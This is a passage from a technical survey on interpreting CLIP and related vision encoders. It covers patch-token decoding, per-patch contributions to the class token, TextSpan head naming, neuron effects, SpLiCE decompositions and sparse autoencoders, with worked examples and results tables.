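Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the patch token entering the last layer, $W_V$ computes its value vector, and $W_O$ is the attention step's output matrix. The patch is processed as if [CLS] attended only to it. This is sensible because [CLS] receives mixtures of such value vectors. *LeGrad* (2024) is a gradient attribution method and does not decode patch tokens. It differentiates with respect to the attention maps of several layers, keeps the positive values and averages them.

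Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a class. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected published results on five datasets. The bypass raised the average mIoU from 12.6 to 28.0 for CLIP's ViT-B/16, but only from 5.4 to 13.7 for the larger ViT-L/14.

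*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* reports that the bypass gave uninterpretable maps for a still larger encoder, the 32-layer image encoder of the 2-billion-parameter model MetaCLIP-2, and leaves that combination out of its results. The paper's hypothesis is that so many layers of attention mix the value vectors across the whole image, so that no vector still corresponds to its own patch. The paper did not test this, but the weaker result for ViT-L/14 is consistent with it.

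Size can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the bypass works well on SigLIP 2. This version sends each patch through the pooling step as if the learned query had attended to that patch alone. In the game with four photographs in a grid, where a random explanation scores 0.25, it scored 0.89 on the Large encoder when the text named one object, compared with 0.53 on the Base encoder, which also uses coarser patches. SigLIP 2's training acted directly on its patch tokens, which may be why they can still be interpreted.

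CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored only 0.30 in the same game, barely above chance. The score rose to 0.86 when *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* measured how much adding the object's name to the text changed each patch's value. Taking this difference removes whatever part of a patch's value is the same for every text. The 0.30 therefore probably reflects a large constant in the patches' values, spread over all four photographs, not a lack of information about the object.

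Schaffer and colleagues object to the idea of repair. They see no reason why patch tokens should match the text, so an inverted map need not mean that anything is wrong with the encoder. This hardly matters for segmentation, where the aim is to label more pixels correctly, but it does matter for explanation, because changing the attention produces vectors that the original encoder never computes. The original map has much the same weakness, though, since CLIP never compares a patch token with a text either.

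### What a patch writes into the class token

CLIP does compute something for every patch that bears on the image embedding, namely what [CLS] copies from it. Liu and colleagues propose reading that instead. In a given layer, let $a_i^h$ be the attention weight that [CLS] gives patch $i$ in head $h$, and let $W_{OV}^h$ combine that head's value and output matrices. The patch's contribution, projected into the space of the text vectors, is

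$$C_i=W\sum_{h} a_i^h\,W_{OV}^h\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_i).$$

One can then compare $C_i$ with a text vector, exactly as in token decoding. Keeping the heads separate instead of summing them gives a way to name what each head does. Grad-ECLIP starts from nearly the same terms, but where Liu and colleagues apply $W$, it weights the terms by the gradient of the image-text score.

The toy transformer shows why this could succeed where token decoding fails. Patch $n$ contributes $\alpha e_n$ to the class token, and the output layer divides by $\alpha$, which recovers $e_n$. In the example, the decoded contributions are 8, 1 and 1 for all three values of $\alpha$, so the contribution map is aligned even when the patch-token map is inverted or flat.

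A patch stores its token $\mathbf{z}_i$ and contributes $C_i$ to the embedding. The token at the board might contain the word CAFE, but if [CLS] gives that patch almost no weight, the word doesn't reach the embedding from there. Even with a large weight, $W_{OV}^h$ can change the stored vector's direction. A token may therefore look nothing like "dog" when $W$ is applied to it directly, but very much like "dog" after the last layer's matrices have acted on it.

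Liu and colleagues compared several readings on photographs from COCO with labelled boxes. The first measure averages the vectors inside a box and checks whether the nearest category name is the right one. The second is the pointing game, scored against the box, and the third is the average response inside the box minus the average outside. These are the results for CLIP's ViT-B/16, all from its last layer:

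| Vector | Correct category | Best patch in box | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch token entering the layer | 5.2% | 15.7% | −0.013 |
| Value vector | 8.4% | 21.8% | 0.000 |
| Patch's own attention output | 35.7% | 48.9% | 0.091 |
| Attention output plus residual | 15.1% | 19.2% | −0.043 |
| Patch token leaving the layer | 11.3% | 19.9% | −0.042 |
| Contribution to [CLS] | 43.1% | 65.7% | 0.275 |

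The negative differences for the patch tokens confirm the inversion on a second dataset. In this layer, the output of the attention step matches the object, and the inversion enters when the residual stream adds the patch's earlier content back in. The MLP isn't responsible, because replacing its output with the same average vector at every patch changed little. This agrees with the toy transformer, in which the patch's own retained content interferes with the reading.

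The first and last rows start from the same patch tokens. Reading the tokens directly gives the correct category 5.2% of the time, and reading what they pass to [CLS] gives it 43.1% of the time. The tokens already contained the information in a form that $W$ alone doesn't decode, and the attention weights helped by giving some patches and heads more weight than others. A poor token-decoding map is therefore weak evidence that the encoder failed to represent the object.

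Results for ViT-L/14 were similar: contributions gave the right category 47.1% of the time, and the final patch tokens did so 8.7% of the time. Contributions in earlier layers are less readable. Four layers from the end of ViT-B/16, they gave the right category only 7.9% of the time.

The segmentation results make the advantage over the bypass less clear. Classifying each patch by its contribution gave an average mIoU of 25.6 on the five datasets, well above the 11.9 of the final patch tokens. But the last layer's value vectors, without any attention weights, gave 26.3. This may be because the weights mainly change the length of a contribution. Length affects the average of the vectors in a box, since the patches that [CLS] attended to dominate it, but not the label of a single patch.

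The complete TraceCLIP method reaches 39.8, using contributions only as a guide:

1. Give each patch a provisional class from its contribution, along with a confidence.
2. Link neighbouring patches. A step between patches of the same class costs 1, and a step between different classes costs 1 plus the lower of the two confidences. Going from a dog patch (0.9) to a grass patch (0.8) therefore costs 1.8.
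3. Average each patch's value vector with those of other patches, giving more weight to patches with similar queries and to those that are cheap to reach.
4. Pass the averages through the rest of the last layer's attention step and the final projection, and compare them with the class names.

On the same five datasets, TraceCLIP scored 39.8 with ViT-B/16 and 39.0 with ViT-L/14, compared with 38.2 and 34.5 for the best earlier method that needs no training. Liu and colleagues took the competitors' figures from other papers and did not rerun them. Averaging over patches with similar queries, without the guide, gave 37.5 for ViT-B/16, so the contributions added only 2.3 points. Most of the 39.8 therefore comes from a kind of averaging that CLIP doesn't perform, and the score is poor evidence about how CLIP recognises a dog. The COCO comparison is more direct evidence on that question.

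Contributions also have limits as explanations. $C_i$ covers only the attention step of one layer, one of many terms that make up the class token. The formula also leaves out the final layer normalisation, so the contributions don't add up to the image embedding. A contribution from the grass may carry information about the dog that earlier layers moved there. For ViT-B/16, the strongest contribution fell outside the object's box in about a third of cases, and the test can't show whether the encoder used the surroundings or stored information about the object there.

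Whether to read a patch's contributions or its stored content depends on what comes after the encoder. In image search with CLIP, only the class token reaches the output, so the contributions matter. When a language model receives the patch tokens instead, the stored content matters, but $W$ and the text vectors are a poor guide to it because the connecting module has learned its own mapping from the tokens.

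## Naming parts of the encoder with text

In each layer, [CLS] copies information from each patch, and each of these contributions is a small part of the image embedding. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the whole embedding into such parts and names them using CLIP's text encoder. Later work on neurons and on other encoders builds on this decomposition.

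### The embedding as a sum

The class token leaves the last layer as its starting value plus whatever each layer added to it. The projection $W$ is linear, so it acts on each addition separately:

$$W\mathbf{z}_L^{\mathrm{[CLS]}}=W\mathbf{z}_0^{\mathrm{[CLS]}}+\sum_{\ell}W\mathbf{a}_\ell^{\mathrm{[CLS]}}+\sum_{\ell}W\mathbf{m}_\ell^{\mathrm{[CLS]}}.$$

The attention terms divide further, because each is a sum over heads $h$ and over the tokens $i$ that the head copied from:

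$$W\mathbf{a}_\ell^{\mathrm{[CLS]}}=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h},\qquad \mathbf{c}_{i,\ell,h}=a_i^{\ell,h}\,W\,W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_i).$$

For the dog photograph in the Large encoder, this gives $24\times16\times257=98{,}688$ vectors, all in the same space as the text vectors. Adding them up over tokens gives the contribution of one head, and adding them up over heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch. (TraceCLIP's patch contributions are the same terms for a single layer.)

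These formulas leave out the final layer normalisation, which subtracts the token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Gandelsman and colleagues record both numbers while the encoder processes the image and then treat them as constants, which makes the step linear and the sum exact for that image. But the standard deviation depends on all the terms, so removing one from the real encoder would also rescale the others.

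They use *mean ablation* to find out which terms matter. They replace a term with its average over many images, keep everything else the same, and measure how much classification accuracy falls. Using the average instead of zero makes sense because a term can be large without distinguishing one image from another. In the invented encoder that adds $(0,10)$ to every image's embedding, setting that term to zero would change every embedding a lot, but mean ablation would change nothing.

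On ImageNet, mean-ablating the direct contributions of all the MLPs lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1% for a ViT-L/14, and by at most about three points for two other sizes. Ablating every attention layer except the last four also made little difference, but ablating those four as well greatly reduced accuracy. The MLPs and early layers may still matter, because the test removes only what a layer adds directly to the class token and leaves intact everything that later layers read from earlier ones.

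### TextSpan

In ViT-L/14, the last four layers have 64 heads. To describe what each of them contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan and gave it a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, written by ChatGPT. For one head, it works as follows:

1. Run the encoder on many images and record the head's contribution $\mathbf{c}_k$ for each image $k$.
2. Project the text vector of each description $j$ onto the space that these contributions span. Call the result $\mathbf{r}_j$.
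3. Compute $\mathbf{r}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}_k$ for all images, and choose the description for which this number varies most.
4. Remove the chosen direction from every $\mathbf{c}_k$ and from every other $\mathbf{r}_j$.
5. Return to step 3 until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's contributions for four images are $(2,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, and the pool contains three descriptions. The contributions have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second.

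| Description | $\mathbf{r}_j$ | Variance, round 1 | What remains of $\mathbf{r}_j$ | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | $(1,0)$ | 4.00 (chosen) | – | – |
| "orange" | $(0.8,0.6)$ | 2.92 | $(0,0.6)$ | 0.36 (chosen) |
| "striped" | $(0,0.5)$ | 0.25 | $(0,0.5)$ | 0.25 |

Each entry in a TextSpan list describes what is left over after the earlier ones, so five colour words in a row are weaker evidence of a colour head than they look. The list for this head begins "red, orange", but the second direction may well have been about stripes. In the second round, the remainders of "orange" and "striped" point in exactly the same direction, and TextSpan picks "orange" only because its remainder is longer.

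### What the heads seemed to do

Some of the real lists are strikingly uniform, while others aren't. These are the first three descriptions for four heads of ViT-L/14:

| Head | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" |
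| Layer 21, head 4 | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" |

Gandelsman and colleagues also found heads for colours, letters and textures. Comparing images by the output of one such head retrieves pictures that are alike in the property it represents. They suggest that a head without a clear theme may have no coherent role, may have a role that no description in the pool captures, or may have a role only in combination with other heads.

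The pool of descriptions also affects which themes appear. After a first look at the results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The pool then contained many colour words that could fill the list for a head that varies with colour.

To check the lists, they replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 chosen descriptions and mean-ablated everything else. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact encoder. This is weaker support for the lists than it seems, because a head in ViT-L/14 has value vectors of $1{,}024/16=64$ numbers, so its output can vary along only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 independent vectors would cover most of them. A more informative result is that the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than both common words and random vectors at every list length, down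 to ten.

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) measured how often a head's descriptions share a theme. They had ChatGPT give each head in six CLIP models a single label based on its descriptions, then checked by hand whether the label fitted at least three of them. Most heads passed in only one of the six models, a ViT-L/14 trained on the LAION-2B dataset (56%). The share was 45% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and lower for all four Base models, one of which reached only 15%. Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to interpret, which is consistent with these figures, although OpenAI's ViT-B/32 came close to its ViT-L/14 with 44%.

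The best evidence for the labels comes from using them to predict the effect of removing heads. The Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds, and CLIP often misclassifies a water bird on land. Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the heads whose descriptions concerned places, mean-ablated their direct contributions, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. For comparison, they removed five random sets of ten heads and kept the best result.

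| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped more than the best random choice in all three models, as expected if the labels are roughly right. The gain for the largest model was small.

Adding up contributions by patch instead of by head gives a map of each patch's contribution for any text. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, thresholding these maps gave an mIoU of 54.5, compared with 47.5 for the best of six earlier explanation methods. Gandelsman and colleagues first subtracted the average map for all the ImageNet class names, which helped somewhat.

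### Neurons act through later attention

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector $\mathbf{w}$ to token $i$, multiplied by its activation $p_i$. The mean-ablation test found that what the neurons add directly to the class token hardly matters. What they add to the patch tokens can still reach the output when a later attention head copies it into [CLS]. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, add up all these routes. For a neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$,

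$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^{\ell',h}(I)\Big)\,W\,W_{OV}^{\ell',h}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The part in brackets is a number that changes with the image. The rest is a fixed vector for each later head, so a neuron's effect can point in as many directions as there are later heads. But replacing every neuron's effect in a layer of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with its main direction, scaled for each image, barely changed ImageNet accuracy. In layer 9, that direction accounted for only 48% of the variance, so the rest must matter little for ImageNet classification, though it may matter for other tasks.

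Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images. A layer of this encoder has 3,072 neurons, so about 60 of them would have a significant effect on an average image.

Gandelsman and colleagues name a neuron by approximating its direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, where the weights can be negative. The descriptions for neuron 4 in layer 9 were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which form a loose theme. Those for neuron 2914 were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect included both cars and boats. Many neurons were polysemantic in this way. Four words are a rough summary of a neuron, since it took 128 descriptions per neuron to approach the original accuracy.

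They then used the mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes, they looked for words that the most relevant neurons associate with the wrong class, then used a language model and an image generator to make pictures of the right object alongside the things those words name. Of 100 generated dog pictures, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer. The average was 0.3 when the words came from random neurons, and 3.3 when they were chosen because their text vectors fit the wrong class. For the other four class pairs, CLIP misclassified only 5% to 8% of the pictures, but each rate was higher than all the baselines. The word lists therefore help predict how CLIP behaves on new images.

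The method deliberately ignores how the rest of the encoder reacts when a neuron is ablated. Accuracy was 52.3% after mean-ablating the activations of all the neurons in layer 9, but 29.6% after mean-ablating only their second-order effects. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to "self-repair", in which later components make up for what is missing. Second-order effects are therefore useful for describing what a neuron writes, but they are a poor guide to what the encoder would do without the neuron, because the later layers do react. The formula also omits a neuron's influence on where later heads attend, which Gandelsman and colleagues list as a limitation.

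*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) extends the approach to CLIP models that use a convolutional network instead of a vision transformer. In these models, a rectifier follows every residual connection, so the output is not a sum over layers. Only the last block can be decomposed cleanly, because it feeds an attention-pooling step. The paper therefore studies pairs made of one neuron in that block and one pooling head.

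They report that each pair's contribution has a single direction, and that rebuilding the embedding from these directions keeps accuracy at 70.7%, compared with 66.9% for one direction per neuron. The single direction follows from the algebra, because a pair's contribution is the neuron's activation, weighted by attention, times one fixed row of the head's matrix. A more informative result is that 20% of the pairs were enough to keep accuracy within about five points of the original. Many pairs were also less polysemantic than whole neurons, though far from all responded to a single concept.

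### Encoders that have no text partner

Encoders such as DeiT and DINOv2 have no text encoder, so there are no text vectors to compare their contributions with. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, get around this in two steps. A program first works backwards from the encoder's output and splits it at every linear operation, which gives contributions $\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_N$ from heads and MLPs even in unusual architectures. The second step learns a linear map $f_i$ for each component, so that the mapped contributions add up to something close to CLIP's embedding $\mathbf{u}$ of the same image. The maps minimise the average over images of

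$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{c}_i),\ \mathbf{u}\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^\top f_i-I\rVert_F .$$

The second term pushes each map towards a rotation. Without it, a map could change what a component appears to do. If a head's output varies by 3 units with shape and 1 unit with texture, a map that multiplies the texture direction by 5 makes this shape head look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that only rotations (or reflections), all scaled by the same constant, preserve every such ranking within and between components.

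DeiT provides a check on the result because its output layer has a vector for each ImageNet class. TextSpan can pick ten class names for a component in DeiT's own space, then pick ten again after the component is mapped to CLIP's space. With one shared map for all components, 8% of the names matched exactly. Separate maps raised this to 15.5%, and the rotation penalty raised it to 18.5%. Chance would be about 1%, so the maps preserve some information, but on average more than eight of the ten names changed. Some names changed to those of closely related classes, which still count as failures under exact matching.

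A learned map can also add meaning that the original encoder lacks. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number, 1 for pictures with grass and 0 for the rest, and 80% of the grassy training pictures show a dog, while none of the others do. The linear map that best predicts a "dog" coordinate in CLIP's space then has a slope of 0.8, so an empty lawn gets a strong "dog" component even though the encoder only detects grass. An unrestricted map can also lose information by shrinking whatever CLIP doesn't represent towards zero. The rotation penalty discourages this, but then the output of a component that responds to something CLIP doesn't represent has to end up somewhere in CLIP's space, where it will be near some word even if that word doesn't describe it.

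For these reasons, results measured on the original encoder are more convincing. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the maps only to select components for a property, then compared images by those components' unmapped outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, the "pattern" components retrieved leopards and the "fabric" components retrieved other glossy bags. These are only a few examples, and they adjusted the number of components for each image. On Waterbirds, mean-ablating ten location components raised the worst-group accuracy of all six encoders they tried, including DINO, which rose from 80.0% to 91.1%. They also found that many components share the same property and that some respond to a property only in combination, so they rank components by a continuous score instead of giving each one a label.

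Mapping the whole embedding can also produce a description of something in the image that did not drive the classifier's prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of an image classified as "cat". An earlier method that maps the complete embedding into CLIP's space returned "cushions", which were visible in the picture. The paper's own method finds the neurons that contributed most to the prediction, generates an artificial image that activates them strongly, and maps the embedding of that image. It returned "whisker spots", which is more plausible. However, the candidate descriptions came from a language model given the predicted class and a vision-language model given both the class and the picture, so most of them would have sounded plausible for a cat.

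### Names from a fixed vocabulary

Researchers were naming neurons before CLIP existed. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts. It compares the area where a neuron is strongly active with the outlines for each concept, and names the neuron after the concept with the greatest overlap. If a neuron is strongly active on 40 patches, a dog covers 60 and they share 30, the overlap is $30/(40+60-30)=0.43$. The method can only name a neuron after a concept that somebody has outlined.

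*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses CLIP instead of outlined images to name neurons. It records a neuron's activation on a large set of images, uses CLIP to score every image against every word in a list, and chooses the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations. This works for neurons in any image network. But if all the dogs in the image set stand on grass, the scores for "dog" and "grass" follow the activations about equally well.

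Both methods name a neuron after the images that activate it, whereas TextSpan and the second-order method name a component after what it writes into the embedding. The two names can differ. For example, a neuron might respond to lettering and push the embedding towards "shop".

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a vocabulary to describe the final image embedding rather than its parts. The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from web captions, with near-duplicates removed. SpLiCE looks for a few entries whose text vectors add up to the embedding.

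First it has to deal with the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues found that two CLIP image embeddings usually have a clearly positive cosine, as do two text vectors, but that the cosines between images and texts cluster closer to zero. The images and the texts occupy two separate cones. If $\boldsymbol\mu_I$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_T$ are the average image and text vectors, then an image $\boldsymbol\mu_I+\mathbf{x}$ and a word $\boldsymbol\mu_T+\mathbf{y}$ have the dot product

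$$\boldsymbol\mu_I\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_T+\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_T+\boldsymbol\mu_I\cdot\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}.$$

The first two terms are the same for every word. The third is a bonus or penalty that depends on the word but not the picture, and only the last compares the picture with the word. If "photograph" gets a bonus of 0.05 and a match of 0.02, it beats "dog" with no bonus and a match of 0.06. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the two averages and rescales the results to length one. Without this step, the decompositions were worse on all three measures that Bhalla and colleagues used.

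With the centred word vectors as the columns of $C$ and the centred image embedding as $\mathbf{z}$, SpLiCE finds the weights $\mathbf{w}\ge0$ that minimise

$$\lVert C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j .$$

The second term makes most weights exactly zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" is hard to interpret, and even antonyms aren't opposites in CLIP's space.

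Suppose the dog photograph has $\mathbf{z}=(0.8,0.6)$, $\lambda=0.2$, and the vocabulary consists of "dog" at $(1,0)$ and "grass" at $(0,1)$. Because these two vectors are at right angles, each weight is the word's dot product with $\mathbf{z}$ minus $\lambda$, which gives 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "grass". The quantity to minimise is then $0.08+0.4=0.48$. If the phrase "dog park" is added at $(0.8,0.6)$, using it alone with a weight of 0.8 gives $0.04+0.32=0.36$, so it replaces both words even though the picture and the encoder have not changed.

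Real decompositions often read like good sets of tags. For one street picture, the list included the words painted on a sign, as one might also expect for the CAFE board. Bhalla and colleagues report that the rebuilt embeddings classify images nearly as well as CLIP's own, but their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from random vectors. They attribute this to "non-semantic" content in CLIP's embeddings that words shouldn't capture, such as lighting or camera angle. This is probably part of the explanation, but words can capture some of this content, since some SpLiCE lists include terms such as "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". Some of the missing content was also plainly semantic, because adding ImageNet's class names to the vocabulary considerably improved accuracy on ImageNet.

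### When the nearest text is the wrong name

These methods all assume that text near a vector names what the vector represents. One problem is that every vector has a nearest text. If 15,000 word vectors were spread evenly over a space of 512 dimensions, a random direction would still have a cosine of about 0.17 with the closest of them. A name therefore needs to be compared with the names that random directions get.

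If the right word is missing, the method builds an answer from whatever is available. SpLiCE described ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which happens to be an excellent description. The results for neuron 2384 in Bu and Gandelsman's network are less fortunate. The images on which it had the largest effect show internet routers, but its top words are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". The vocabulary did contain "routers", which was the top word when they paired the neuron with one particular head. So the failure came from summarising several directions as one, and a longer word list wouldn't have fixed it. (Some visual features may have no textual counterpart at all, which is one motivation for sparse autoencoders.)

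Related words cause the opposite problem, because too many names fit. "An image with dogs" is among the top five descriptions for at least four heads of ViT-L/14, so it can't be the specific role of any of them. Things that often appear together in the data have a similar effect. SpLiCE's summary of the monarch butterfly class prominently featured "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the class's validation pictures contain purple flowers. The summary is accurate about the pictures, but it doesn't show whether CLIP needs the flowers to recognise the butterfly.

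The modality gap also affects what a name means, because centring gives better tags but CLIP's own image-text scores use the uncentred vectors and so include the fixed bonuses that centring removes. TextSpan partly avoids this problem because it uses only the variation between images, which excludes anything constant in a head's output. However, it doesn't centre the text vectors, so if a head's output varies along the component that all texts share, every description's score rises at once.

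An accurate name describes a vector's direction but doesn't show that the model relies on it. Testing that requires changing something. Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from the SpLiCE decompositions of portrait photographs. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. The words therefore carried much of the information about glasses in the decomposition. But the edit changed SpLiCE's reconstruction and not the encoder, so it doesn't establish which parts of CLIP detect glasses. The Waterbirds ablations come closer to testing what the model relies on because they remove the encoder's own terms, though they remove only the direct effects of those terms.

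Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that a direction can detect a concept well and still be the wrong one to change. They studied the language-model side of three vision-language models, including Gemma 3. For each of six colours, they obtained one direction by training a small classifier to detect the colour and another by subtracting the overall average activation from the average for that colour. They then swapped one colour's direction for another's and asked the model what colour the object in a photograph was. The directions computed from averages changed the answer more reliably than the classifiers' directions. Their explanation is that a classifier may learn any shortcut that separates its training examples, whether or not the model uses it.

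## Learning visual features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from the encoder's own activations, without labels or a vocabulary. People work out afterwards what each direction responds to. By contrast, TextSpan works with the encoder's existing heads, and SpLiCE takes its directions from a list of words.

### Why neurons are poor units

It would be simpler to study neurons one at a time, and a few of them do seem to stand for a single concept. In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, which respond consistently to a concept across modalities, as Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) summarise it in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. The best-known one responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". (It sits in the image encoder, which receives no captions, so the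 word has to appear in the picture, as CAFE does in the dog photograph.)

Many neurons are much less tidy. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe one that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers. Such a neuron is polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. (By "neuron" they mean a coordinate of the class token or the final embedding, not one of the MLP's intermediate numbers.)

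A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. An encoder that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't use a separate neuron for each concept, but it can use a separate direction for each. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so thousands of directions can coexist with little overlap between any two. These small overlaps add up, so the scheme works only if each image contains few of the concepts.

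The coordinates of CLIP's final embedding could fail to line up with concepts even without superposition. Rotating the image and text embeddings together doesn't change CLIP's loss, so nothing in the loss would make the coordinates match concepts, even if there were fewer concepts than coordinates. Pach and colleagues trained an SAE with exactly as many features as the embedding has coordinates. About 90% of its features scored higher than the original coordinates on a measure of the similarity of the images that activate each one. Extra features can't explain this improvement, so at least part of the problem seems to be that the original coordinates don't point in directions that match concepts.

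### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers, such as the class token after some layer. An SAE turns it into a longer list of numbers, the code $\mathbf{c}$, and then back into an approximation of $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{b}.$$

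ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the encoder's activation space, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{c}$ is the amount of that direction in $\mathbf{h}$. An SAE feature is one such direction together with its entry. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and its size divided by $d$ is the expansion factor. Training minimises

$$\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j c_j .$$

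SpLiCE minimises nearly the same expression. The second term again pushes most entries of the code to zero, but the directions are now learned.

Suppose an encoder has two numbers to work with and represents three concepts: "dog" at $(1,0)$, "lettering" at $(-0.5,\,0.866)$ and "grass" at $(-0.5,\,-0.866)$. The first coordinate is polysemantic, since it is −0.5 for both lettering and grass. A patch with two units of lettering has $\mathbf{h}=(-1,\,1.732)$. Let the three directions be the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and set the biases to zero. Then

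$$W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}=(-1,\,2,\,-1),\qquad \mathbf{c}=(0,\,2,\,0),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=2\,(-0.5,\,0.866)=\mathbf{h}.$$

The code's only nonzero entry is for lettering, and that one direction of the three is enough to rebuild the activation exactly. If the patch also contains two units of dog, the activation becomes $(1,\,1.732)$ and the code becomes $(1,1,0)$. The nonzero entries match the right two concepts, but each is half the true amount because the two directions partly cancel. With hundreds of dimensions, the directions usually overlap much less.

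The penalty also makes the amounts in the code too small, an effect known as shrinkage. For the patch with only lettering, a code with an amount $c$ of lettering has a loss of $(2-c)^2+\lambda c$, which is smallest at $c=2-\lambda/2$. At $\lambda=0.4$, the best code contains 1.8 units of lettering instead of 2, and a concept present at less than 0.2 units is left out of the code.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of each code. In the example, $k=1$ gives exactly 2 units. But $k$ is the same for an image of an empty sky and one of a crowded street. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $n\times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ activations, so a busy image can use more features than a plain one. Gated SAEs use one set of weights to determine whether a feature is active and another to estimate how strongly. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared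 the ReLU, TopK and gated versions in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* and found little difference between them when using the codes for classification.

Two further designs are both called "Matryoshka" but nest different things. The one Pach and colleagues use nests groups of features. It trains the first sixteenth of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and likewise the first three sixteenths, the first seven sixteenths and the full set. This encourages the earliest features to be broad. Zaigrajew and colleagues nest features by strength. They reconstruct each activation from its 2 strongest features, then its 4 strongest, then 8 and so on, and train on the sum of the reconstruction errors. After training they can remove the limit, so each image uses as many features as the ReLU leaves active.

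### Class token or patch tokens

An SAE trained on the class token or the final embedding gives one code per image, which describes what the encoder represents about the whole image but not where anything is. An SAE trained on patch tokens gives one code per patch, so each feature can be mapped across the image. This also provides more training data, since CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces 256 patch vectors from a 224-pixel image instead of a single vector. As with token decoding, the map shows where the encoder stores information, not where in the image that information came from.

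| Work | Encoder | Activations | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | class token after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23; final embedding | 768 to 65,536 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 | final embedding | 4,096 to 24,576 |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, 40 layers | class token after every layer | 12,288 per layer |

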